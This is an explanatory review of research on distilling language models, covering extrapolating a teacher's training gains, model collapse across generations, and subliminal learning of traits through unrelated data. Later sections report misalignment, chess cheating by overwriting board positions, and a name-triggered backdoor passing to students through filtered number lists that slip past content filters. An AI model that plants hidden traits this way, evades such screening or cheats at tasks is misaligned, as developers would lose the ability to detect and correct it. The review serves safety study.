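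The students were also larger than their teachers, so their results can't be attributed to the check alone. The same students scored 45.7 after on-policy distillation without a check, but that is a different training method. The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they also reflect how quickly each method worked.

### Transferring what the teacher learned

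Imitation can harm a student that is already better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 56.7 on AIME 2024. Their teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a smaller R1 student given extra reinforcement learning, which scored 51.3. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the larger model's score to about 50.

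JustRL-1.5B had improved a great deal, from 28.5, and this improvement could still be useful. Several methods from 2026 compare a teacher before and after reinforcement learning and apply only the difference to the student. In idealised form, they all aim for the same distribution:

target(v) ∝ start(v) · [after(v) / before(v)]^λ

start(v) is the probability that the untrained student gives to token v, and before(v) and after(v) are the teacher's probabilities for v before and after its own training. The ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one, and λ sets how strongly to apply the teacher's change.

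For example, a model might have to choose between a good approach and a bad one. Training moved a small teacher from even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the good approach. A stronger student already has odds of 4 to 1. Imitating the teacher would lower the student's probability of choosing well from 80% to 67%. Applying the teacher's change with λ = 1 would instead double the student's odds to 8 to 1, raising the probability to 89%.

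Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their version generalised on-policy distillation in *Learning beyond Teacher*. In their main experiments, the teacher was the student after reinforcement learning, so "start" and "before" are the same model. With λ = 1, the target is the teacher, and the method becomes ordinary on-policy distillation. They set λ to 1.25, which pushes the student past the teacher in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved the teacher.

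*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of smaller models to build the target and trains the student to match it. Feng and colleagues' Direct On-Policy Distillation uses the logarithm of after(v)/before(v) as a reward for each token and penalizes the student for moving too far from its starting point.

The table compares the three. The first two rows give averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two Harvard–MIT tournaments, and the other rows give scores on AIME 2024 alone.

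| Method and student | Student before | Teacher | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised, Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Weak-to-strong, Qwen3-8B | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
| Direct, R1's 7B student | 56.7 | 51.3 | about 50 | 63.1 |
| Direct, Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 51.3 | – | 77.6 |

The student started out better than its teacher only in the last two rows. In the second row, the teacher is smaller than the student but was far better at mathematics. The first two experiments ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off. Yu and colleagues' student reached 68.9 on AIME 2024, but Alibaba had already distilled a Qwen3-8B that scored 74.4 with reasoning on. Some of the improvement may therefore be ability the model already had in reasoning mode.

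To check whether the student had surpassed its teacher only because the teacher hadn't finished learning, Yang, Liu and colleagues gave the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average rose from 46.0 to 46.9, still below the 48.0 that the student reached after 50 steps of distillation. Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable, perhaps because the student began to exploit tokens whose ratios happened to be too high. With a much stronger teacher of 30 billion parameters, extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average from 42.6 to 45.3, but the teacher scored 59.7.

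Yu and colleagues also replaced the trained teacher with two untrained models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The difference between them gives a rough direction from less able to more able. The student's mathematics average rose from 17.0 to 23.0, although the two models scored only 14.9 and 1.7. On programming, the student of the trained teacher scored 60.9, above ordinary on-policy distillation (58.7) but slightly below the teacher (61.5).

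The main attraction of Direct On-Policy Distillation is that it saves compute. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 320 hours for one with 7 billion. Transferring the small model's improvement to the larger one took only 4 more hours on 8 GPUs, and gave better scores than the same number of steps on the large model. The method has a narrow working range, though, and did best with training answers cut off at 2,000 tokens. Longer answers often contain text that neither of the small models would have written, and the ratio between their probabilities for that text can be large but meaningless.

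Park and colleagues compared these methods with their own, called on-policy reverse distillation, on the three tasks described above.

| Training of the 8B students | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2 |
| Direct On-Policy Distillation | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' correct answers | 48.6 |
| Weak-to-strong on-policy distillation | 49.2 |
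| On-policy reverse distillation | 60.8 |
| 4B teachers, for comparison | 44.0 |

Direct On-Policy Distillation did worse than plain imitation here. These students started far below their teachers, so receiving only the teacher's change may not have been enough for them to catch up. Park and colleagues also used the settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for the new tasks, which may have disadvantaged the rival methods.

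Their own method starts from the student's reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers. Each check produces an update g to the student's logits. The teacher's change supplies only a direction d, and the software strengthens the part of the update that lies along it:

new update = g + λ · (d · g) · d

With λ = 0.5, that part becomes 1.5 times as large. If the check's results push the student away from the teacher, the formula strengthens that move too, though the software phases this in gradually. The teacher can therefore speed up learning without setting its goal. On the puzzles about liars, a teacher that solved 29% helped a student reach about 88%. But the method needs answers that a program can check and some attempts that do better than others. In another test, a small student wrote mostly invalid answers, so there was often no update to strengthen.

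### What a chain of students loses

Each of these methods trains one student once. If that student then teaches another, and so on, errors can build up. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse.

A normal distribution is enough to show how it happens. Draw 100 samples from one with a variance of 1, then fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Draw 100 samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so each fitted variance is on average 1% too small. After n generations,

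expected variance = (1 − 1/100)ⁿ

The average variance is 90% of the original after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. A few chains that keep a high variance by chance raise this average, and a typical chain has about 13% of the original variance after 100 generations.

Correcting the 1% bias doesn't solve the problem. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance keeps its average over many chains at 1, but the variance of a typical chain still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. A chain that loses variance by chance retains no information about what it lost. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance of every chain eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts away from its starting value.

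In text, rare content disappears first. A phrase that occurs in one document out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 1,000 documents, and a model that exactly copied the frequencies in those documents would never write it again. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare events early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data. Errors also arise when a model is too simple to fit the data or when training fits it poorly.

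To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next generation was trained on these continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more of the text that the first model was very likely to write, but also some that it would almost never have written. Performance fell clearly when the researchers discarded the original articles, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of them in each generation.

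The models generated text by searching for likely continuations, which probably sped up the collapse because it removes variety even before the next model trains. Kim and Rush's translations had the same weakness, but their chain stopped after one student.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't throw away all their old data when they train a new model. They compared models trained only on the latest generation's synthetic data with models trained on that data plus everything collected before.

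For linear regression they could calculate the result exactly. With T samples per generation, d input variables and noise of variance σ², the expected error after n generations is

Replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

Accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement makes the error 100 times as large as in the first generation, while accumulation makes it 1.63 times as large. Accumulation limits the error because the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise contributes 1/n² to the squared error.

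If each generation discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the total would have been if all the data had been kept, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, reaching about five times its original level after 100 generations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similar results when they trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Loss on the test stories rose with each generation when newly generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. With replacement, the models deteriorated faster when the researchers sampled at a lower temperature. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that a chain can preserve its starting data, whatever that data is. In a separate test with generated faces, accumulating data slowed the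 decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

A bounded error can still be a poor result. With 100 times as many real samples, the regression error would fall to roughly a hundredth of its first value instead of rising to 1.63 times that value. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for errors that keep growing, so a chain with a bounded error can collapse under the first definition but not under theirs. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave so much synthetic data in the mixture that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data.

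### How much real data is enough?

In the example of the normal distribution, if 10 of the 100 samples in every generation come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value instead of falling towards zero. Larger samples also help, because each generation loses a share of the variance equal to one divided by the sample size. If the sample size grew from 100 to 400, then 900 and so on, the expected variance would stay above 98% of its original value, however many generations there were.

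Real models are harder to analyse, and studies differ on how much real data they need to avoid collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a small share of synthetic data did serious damage and others in which mixing in real data prevented collapse completely. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. Even accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. No single ratio of real to synthetic data is therefore safe for every model.

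Checking synthetic data also brings in outside information. If each student in a chain reproduces 95% of its teacher's correct answers and learns nothing else, only about 60% of the original correct answers remain after ten generations. Using a program to remove wrong answers before the next student trains on them gives each student a chance to improve on its teacher, as Park and colleagues' students did.

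But the program can't restore the ability to solve a problem that no model in the chain solves any more. Selection can also reduce variety, since a filter may keep a hundred copies of the usual solution and none of an unusual one. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

### Which assumptions fit current practice?

Developers training large models in 2026 still have the human text collected before chatbots became common, and their training sets have grown, so total replacement describes their practice poorly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens in three generations. Developers also choose and rewrite synthetic text instead of taking whatever a model produces. Kang and colleagues got good results from mixing rephrased and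 ordinary web text, which fits the theory that mixing is much safer than replacement.

Real chains are also short and rarely use distillation alone. R1's training combined an earlier version's traces with more reinforcement learning, and most specialist models are trained with rewards before they are used as teachers. Rewards add information that pure copying lacks, so the theorems about endless resampling don't directly apply to these chains.

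Accumulation is also an imperfect description, because its guarantee applies when the original data stays in the mixture, and a developer who fine-tunes a student only on another model's answers may include no human text at that stage. The student's pretraining offers some protection, but Shumailov and colleagues started from a pretrained model each time and their models still deteriorated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated training on purely synthetic data brings diminishing and eventually negative returns, and that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than using many.

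Automatic checks also work much better for mathematics and code than for history, writing style or obscure facts. A chain of students could therefore lose rare knowledge while its scores on reasoning tests kept rising. Developers could detect this loss by testing each generation on uncommon facts, and prevent some of it by returning to human-written sources. Those sources become harder to find as the web fills with unlabelled generated text.

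## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

A student usually learns what its training text contains, but it can also acquire a teacher's trait from text whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

There is strong evidence that a preference can pass through data that never mentions it. There is good but more limited evidence that broad misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, can too. It is much less certain whether either happens when companies build ordinary models.

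### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation. The prompt included the words "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then showed the teacher a few random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489 and 550, and asked it to continue the list.

A program threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model and never saw the owl prompt. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

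Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's favourite animal whatever the teacher prefers, so the researchers trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* paper, reports that with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students of teachers with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

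The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers, although *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that numbers gave the strongest effect. Cloud and colleagues also used reasoning traces in experiments with a misaligned teacher.

### Repeating the experiment

Nobody can repeat the GPT-4.1 experiment exactly anymore, because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service it used. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with models that anyone can download. They confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but found it weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B.

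A preference for a politician also transferred. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Qwen refused 20% to 25% of these questions before training, and the students of teachers that favored a politician refused fewer. Not every trait transferred. Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

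The training data gave little sign of the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from those generated by an ordinary teacher. Given one example of each, it would identify them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training on the numbers still had a large effect on the students. When asked for a favourite animal, the original Qwen model gave a usable answer about 99% of the time, but the students did so only about half the time. Many of their unusable answers expressed the preference in an unexpected form, so their exact scores are harder to interpret.

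Chess moves also carried preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers, and ordinary prose can carry them too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the training data consisted of faithful paraphrases, with any that changed the original meaning filtered out. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the original text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

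A trait can also survive a chain of students. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, and each started a chain of ten students. Every student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth students in 21.1%, while the base model never did in 300 attempts. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the number filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

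Several research groups obtained these results with several kinds of data, so the owl result is very unlikely to have been a fluke. The results also show that the effect depends heavily on the trait and the model. In Qwen, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect with more animals than the original study had, but they did not find it at all in Llama 3.1 (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). The next section examines why the effect fails in some settings, including most where the teacher and student have different base models.

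### When a related trait transfers instead

A student may end up preferring something similar to what its teacher preferred. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours and trained students on their numbers. For each student, they measured the change in its preference for all 30 colours:

gain = average over questions of log (p after / p before)

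Here p is the probability that the student names a given colour when someone asks for its favourite. If "green" rises from 2% to 6%, its gain in log p is log 3, or 1.10. If "emerald" rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its gain is log 2, or 0.69. Green has then gained more even if the teacher's favourite was emerald, as happened in one experiment.

Zhao and Zhong also tested 30 cities and 30 animals, several models, and training data that included chemical symbols, Python code and solutions to arithmetic problems. The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, compared with about 30 expected if the gains were random. The signal therefore contains some information about the exact trait, but it is not very precise. In all 30 versions of the experiment, gains were larger among related traits, such as similar colours or cities in the same region, than among unrelated ones.

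A developer who tests a student only for its teacher's known trait could therefore miss a change. The developer could also wrongly infer the teacher's trait from the student's, since a student's preference for green doesn't prove that its teacher preferred green.

### From numbers to pictures

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait learned from numbers would affect how a model handles images. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both text and images as input, and trained each student on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher with a strong preference for a particular animal, colour, pattern, art style or object.

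The researchers then showed the students unrelated pictures and examined the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They measured how far these representations had shifted towards the teacher's trait, as a percentage of the usual distance between pictures of the trait and other pictures. The representations shifted towards the trait in 53 of 56 students. The average shift for animals and colours was 5.4%, compared with 0.8% when the students were trained on only 10,000 sequences.

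The animals also appeared in generated pictures. The image generator Qwen-Image uses Qwen3-VL-8B to interpret prompts, so the researchers replaced that component with a student and left the rest unchanged. With the prompt "My favorite cute creature", a cat student raised the share of pictures showing cats by 8.9 percentage points. Owl, leopard, lion and tiger students, each tested with a different prompt, raised the share showing their own animals by four to nine points. Colour, pattern and art-style students had almost no effect on the pictures.

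The same study raises the question of whether students in the owl experiment learned their teacher's love of owls or only that owls matter. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They seem to have learned that cats matter, but not the teacher's attitude towards them. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, however. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

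Some of what looks like an inherited preference may therefore be a greater tendency to mention the subject. The original experiments can't separate the two, because their teachers always favored the subject.

### Misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues also had a misaligned teacher write number sequences, then filtered out numbers with bad associations. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), which followed the same approach, excluded 666 and 911, among others. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues' student still produced harmful outputs. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* that students trained on the misaligned teacher's code or reasoning traces also inherited the misalignment.

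Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, which made it behave badly on other subjects too. This model then served as the teacher, answering harmless prompts on 29 subjects, and another model removed any answers that were still misaligned. In a second version, the prompts were mathematics problems.

The students started from the original Llama model, which gave coherent but misaligned answers to medical and sports questions 6.7% of the time. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time. The table shows the students' rates.

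| What the student learned from | Varied prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full distribution | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The varied prompts included requests for advice, and the teachers had learned to give bad advice. A filter can remove openly harmful answers but miss a slight lean towards bad advice, so the rates in that column may partly reflect ordinary learning from content. Mathematics is a better test of hidden transfer. Its rates are much lower but still about four times the original model's.

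In another test, the student read correct solutions that the teacher hadn't written, and learned from the teacher's full distribution. Its misalignment rate was 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. Checking the text would have been useless because none of it came from the misaligned model.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless, which might explain part of the increase. But when Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students by the same three methods, the students returned to nearly the original model's level. This suggests the teacher matters more than the training itself.

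*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested a more specific kind of bad behaviour, cheating at chess. The teacher played against a program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. The researchers made the teacher cheat in nearly every game by using a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They then had the teacher write 100,000 number sequences.

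Three students learned from these sequences and from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of ordinary teachers, or of teachers with random steering vectors, did so in at most 7.3%. Each of the three students played only 64 games, but their rates were similar, at 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%.

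In the same study, a teacher passed on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers answered these prompts in French 23.5% of the time, and never did so when the name was a man's. Without the teacher's probabilities, students needed 50 times as much data to learn the rule, and the effect was weaker.

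Even a skill can pass this way. Training a student on 11,000 of a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%.

Misaligned behaviour can therefore pass through data that looks harmless, at least when teacher and student start from the same model. There is less evidence for this than for the transfer of preferences, and three of the four researchers behind *Beyond Owls* also worked on the original paper. Askin and colleagues tested it separately, but their main results involve ordinary language rather than numbers, and their teachers were far more misaligned than any model a company would knowingly use.

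### Through a judge's scores

A student may not need to see the teacher's text or token probabilities to pick up its trait. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a judge model gives each of the student's answers a single score, and training favours answers that score above the average for their prompt. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) examined a related method, in which a biased judge rates number sequences and the student learns from its preferences.

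Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a copy of the student's own base model as the judge and gave it a favourite animal. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words, and each list's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to it. A second student started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts, but its judge had a different favourite animal. Comparing the two students removed the changes that any judge would have caused.

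The researchers ran 48 versions of the experiment, one for each combination of two students with fewer than two billion parameters, two ways of creating the judge's preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two versions failed because the students couldn't write enough valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's by more than chance could easily explain. The statistical method allows about one in 20 such positive results to be false, so perhaps one of the 17 is.

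The effects were tiny. In a typical successful case, the odds of naming one animal over the other differed by about 7% between the two students. If one student were equally likely to name either animal, the other would favour its judge's animal by about 52 to 48. The animals that the students actually named changed noticeably in only two versions, and neither result is statistically secure after accounting for the number of tests.

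Another experiment supports the claim that the judge's preference caused the shift. In two of the successful versions, Kim and Choi replaced each judge's score with the average of the two judges' scores. The students still changed about as much overall, but the difference in their preferences disappeared. When the judge came from another model family, they detected no transfer in any of the 46 versions.

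Further experiments used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only numbers or invented words. Across 12 versions of the experiment, six students had shifted measurably by the end of training, two of them away from the judge's preference. Harshness and rudeness showed up in some students' answers about themselves, but changed their implied choices by about one percentage point at most.

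Developers usually ask a judge model to assess how good an answer is, but Kim and Choi's experiment used the probability that the judge would have written the answer. That probability reflects all of the judge's writing habits, so it may carry hidden preferences more easily than a grade does. For invented words, part of the signal was that judges favoured strings sharing letters with their animal's name. Six of the successful versions of the experiment used numbers, which had no such link.

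### Does it happen in ordinary development?

None of these experiments used a company's real training process, but some real processes resemble them. When specialists are merged, the teachers and the student usually share a base model, and the student learns from token scores or probabilities. Learning from either transferred misalignment in Askin and colleagues' experiments. Hidden transfer is much less likely for R1's students, which came from other model families and learned only from text.

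The traits in the experiments were also unusually strong. Researchers told teachers to think about owls all the time, or trained them until most of their answers were harmful. Each student learned from one teacher and usually from one narrow kind of data. A company's teacher model would more likely have a mild, unnoticed fault, and its output might be only part of the student's training data.

This doesn't necessarily make real training safer. Dubiński and colleagues point out that production datasets are larger and more varied, which could strengthen transfer. They didn't test that possibility, and they say they haven't established how much the effect matters in production. Some of their strongest results also depended on restricting LoRA to the attention layers, which isn't standard practice.

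Real data may also contain traces of the trait itself. If a teacher gives slightly reckless medical advice and its student does the same, the student could have learned this from the advice in its training data. To show that the transfer was subliminal, researchers would have to remove all such examples and compare the student with one trained in the same way by a teacher without the trait.

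## How does subliminal learning work, and when does it fail?

In most of these experiments, traits passed only between models that started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains why. If a student shares its teacher's starting weights and imitates the teacher on any input, its first small training step never goes against the direction in which the teacher changed. The theorem doesn't explain how a list of numbers can make a language model prefer owls, or why this works with some animals, models and training methods but not others. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which don't fully agree.

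### Why a shared start matters

Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights w₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student, still at w₀, learns to imitate the teacher on an input x, which may have nothing to do with the teacher's training. Let g be the gradient of the model's output at x, which lists the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Because Δ is small, the teacher's output at x differs from the student's by about the inner product g · Δ, which is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of Δ.

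If the student's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one training step with learning rate η changes its weights by

student's step = η (g · Δ) g

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

(student's step) · Δ = η (g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. If the model has several outputs, each contributes its own square.

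In a linear model with two weights, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. If the teacher's weights change by (1, 1) and the input is (1, 0.2), the teacher's output rises by 1.2. The student's step is proportional to 1.2 times the input, or (1.2, 0.24), and the inner product of that step with the teacher's change is proportional to 1.44. The student's second weight also moves towards the teacher's, even though the second input is small.

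A trait can pass from teacher to student in the same way. If one small training step lowered the teacher's loss on answers praising owls, a student step that has a positive inner product with it will also lower the student's loss on those answers, even if the student trained only on numbers.

This guarantee is weak. With the input (1, −1), the two models' outputs are equal and the student learns nothing. With (1, −0.2), the step is proportional to (0.8, −0.16), so the student's second weight moves away from the teacher's. The inner product is still positive, but a behaviour that depended mainly on the second weight would change in the wrong direction. The guarantee also doesn't cover how large the effect will be or whether it will be noticeable in the student's answers.

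It also covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps aren't guaranteed to move the student toward the teacher, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of that change. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many steps. They show that part of each step keeps its non-negative form, but they assume, without proof, that the rest is noise that averages out.

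This guarantee doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights. The same weight can have different effects in two networks that started from different random values, so a change that makes one network prefer owls may not have that effect in the other.

### The digit experiment

Small image classifiers offer a simpler test than language models. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, using a network with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its three extra outputs also changed, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.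 Its training included no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Kitkana and Arora also measured how closely each training step aligned with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The alignment was positive at 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When they removed this component from the steps, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. So in this network, the alignment that the theory predicts for the first step continued through training and caused the transfer.

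They also tried a proposed defence that keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training and then gradually loosens this constraint. Other researchers had reported that it prevented transfer in small language models, but here it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

Li and colleagues ran a version of the experiment to find out which conditions the transfer needs.

| Student | Digits recognised |
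|---|---|
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same start as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layers | 73.1% |
| Same start, training only the weights of the extra outputs | 8.4% |

The transfer depended on the teacher and student starting with the same weights, and it happened almost entirely in the hidden layers, which both kinds of output use. Random noise worked better as input than real pictures of digits. Li and colleagues argue that noise activates more of the network, so the student can learn more of what the teacher learned.

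They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that loved cats. Its students named cats as their favourite animal in 91% of answers after training on random numbers, 63% after gibberish and 34% after answers to medical questions, compared with about 3% for the original model. The order fits their argument. But facts also constrain medical answers more than random lists, so the teacher's preference may have less room to affect the text.

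### Which tokens carry the trait?

Researchers first looked for the trait in particular tokens, because a language model has no meaningless extra outputs. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are linked. According to Amjith and colleagues, Zur's team found that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and that a prompt containing "087" can make a model favour owls.

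Such links between tokens can arise because a language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its last internal layer. Qwen2.5-7B calculates logits (scores) for about 150,000 tokens from only 3,584 numbers, so it can't adjust them all independently. A teacher model that favors owls might therefore write "087" slightly more often than usual, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to write "owl".

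Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the preference even when trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might produce lists of digits that differ in only one place. When the researchers excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

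This makes sense because a digit that every teacher would have written can't show which teacher wrote it. But it doesn't explain how the remaining digits give the student a preference. Linked tokens don't fully explain this either. If a student had only become more likely to write "cat", it should sometimes name cats when asked which animal it hates. In tests by Amjith and colleagues, students of cat-loving teachers never did.

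The signal is also easy to destroy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer or paraphrasing the training text removes it. The paper compares the teacher to a random network, where the link between a preference and a particular list of numbers is essentially an accident of the weights. A slightly different list may therefore be linked to another preference or to none.

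### A learned steering vector

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed a fuller explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that prompting the teacher is mostly like adding a steering vector to its activations. The vector changes what the teacher says about animals. It also changes which numbers the teacher writes, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes any mention of animals but leaves the altered numbers. The student can predict these numbers better by learning the same vector, which also changes what the student says about animals.

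The researchers computed the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between the model's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one over many requests for numbers. The student's vector is the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned student and the original model on the same requests. It grew steadily more similar to the teacher's vector during training. The researchers then added and removed these vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

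| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add the teacher's vector to a model without the trait prompt while it writes numbers | Students acquire the preference |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The model shows the preference without any training |
| Undo the student's change along its vector | The student loses more than half of the preference |

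Adding the teacher's vector to Qwen also made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, and the improvement was about a third of what the full prompt gave. Training on the numbers should therefore push a student towards the vector. The vector doesn't explain the whole effect, since adding it to Qwen produced a weaker preference for cats than fine-tuning did. The researchers got similar results with code and paraphrased text, and with a teacher that got its preference from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

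Amjith and colleagues found independent support in experiments with images. They added a student's average change to every token in the original model, which shifted the model's representations of unrelated pictures towards the trait about twice as far as the student's had. This also raised the share of generated pictures showing cats by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the cat students.

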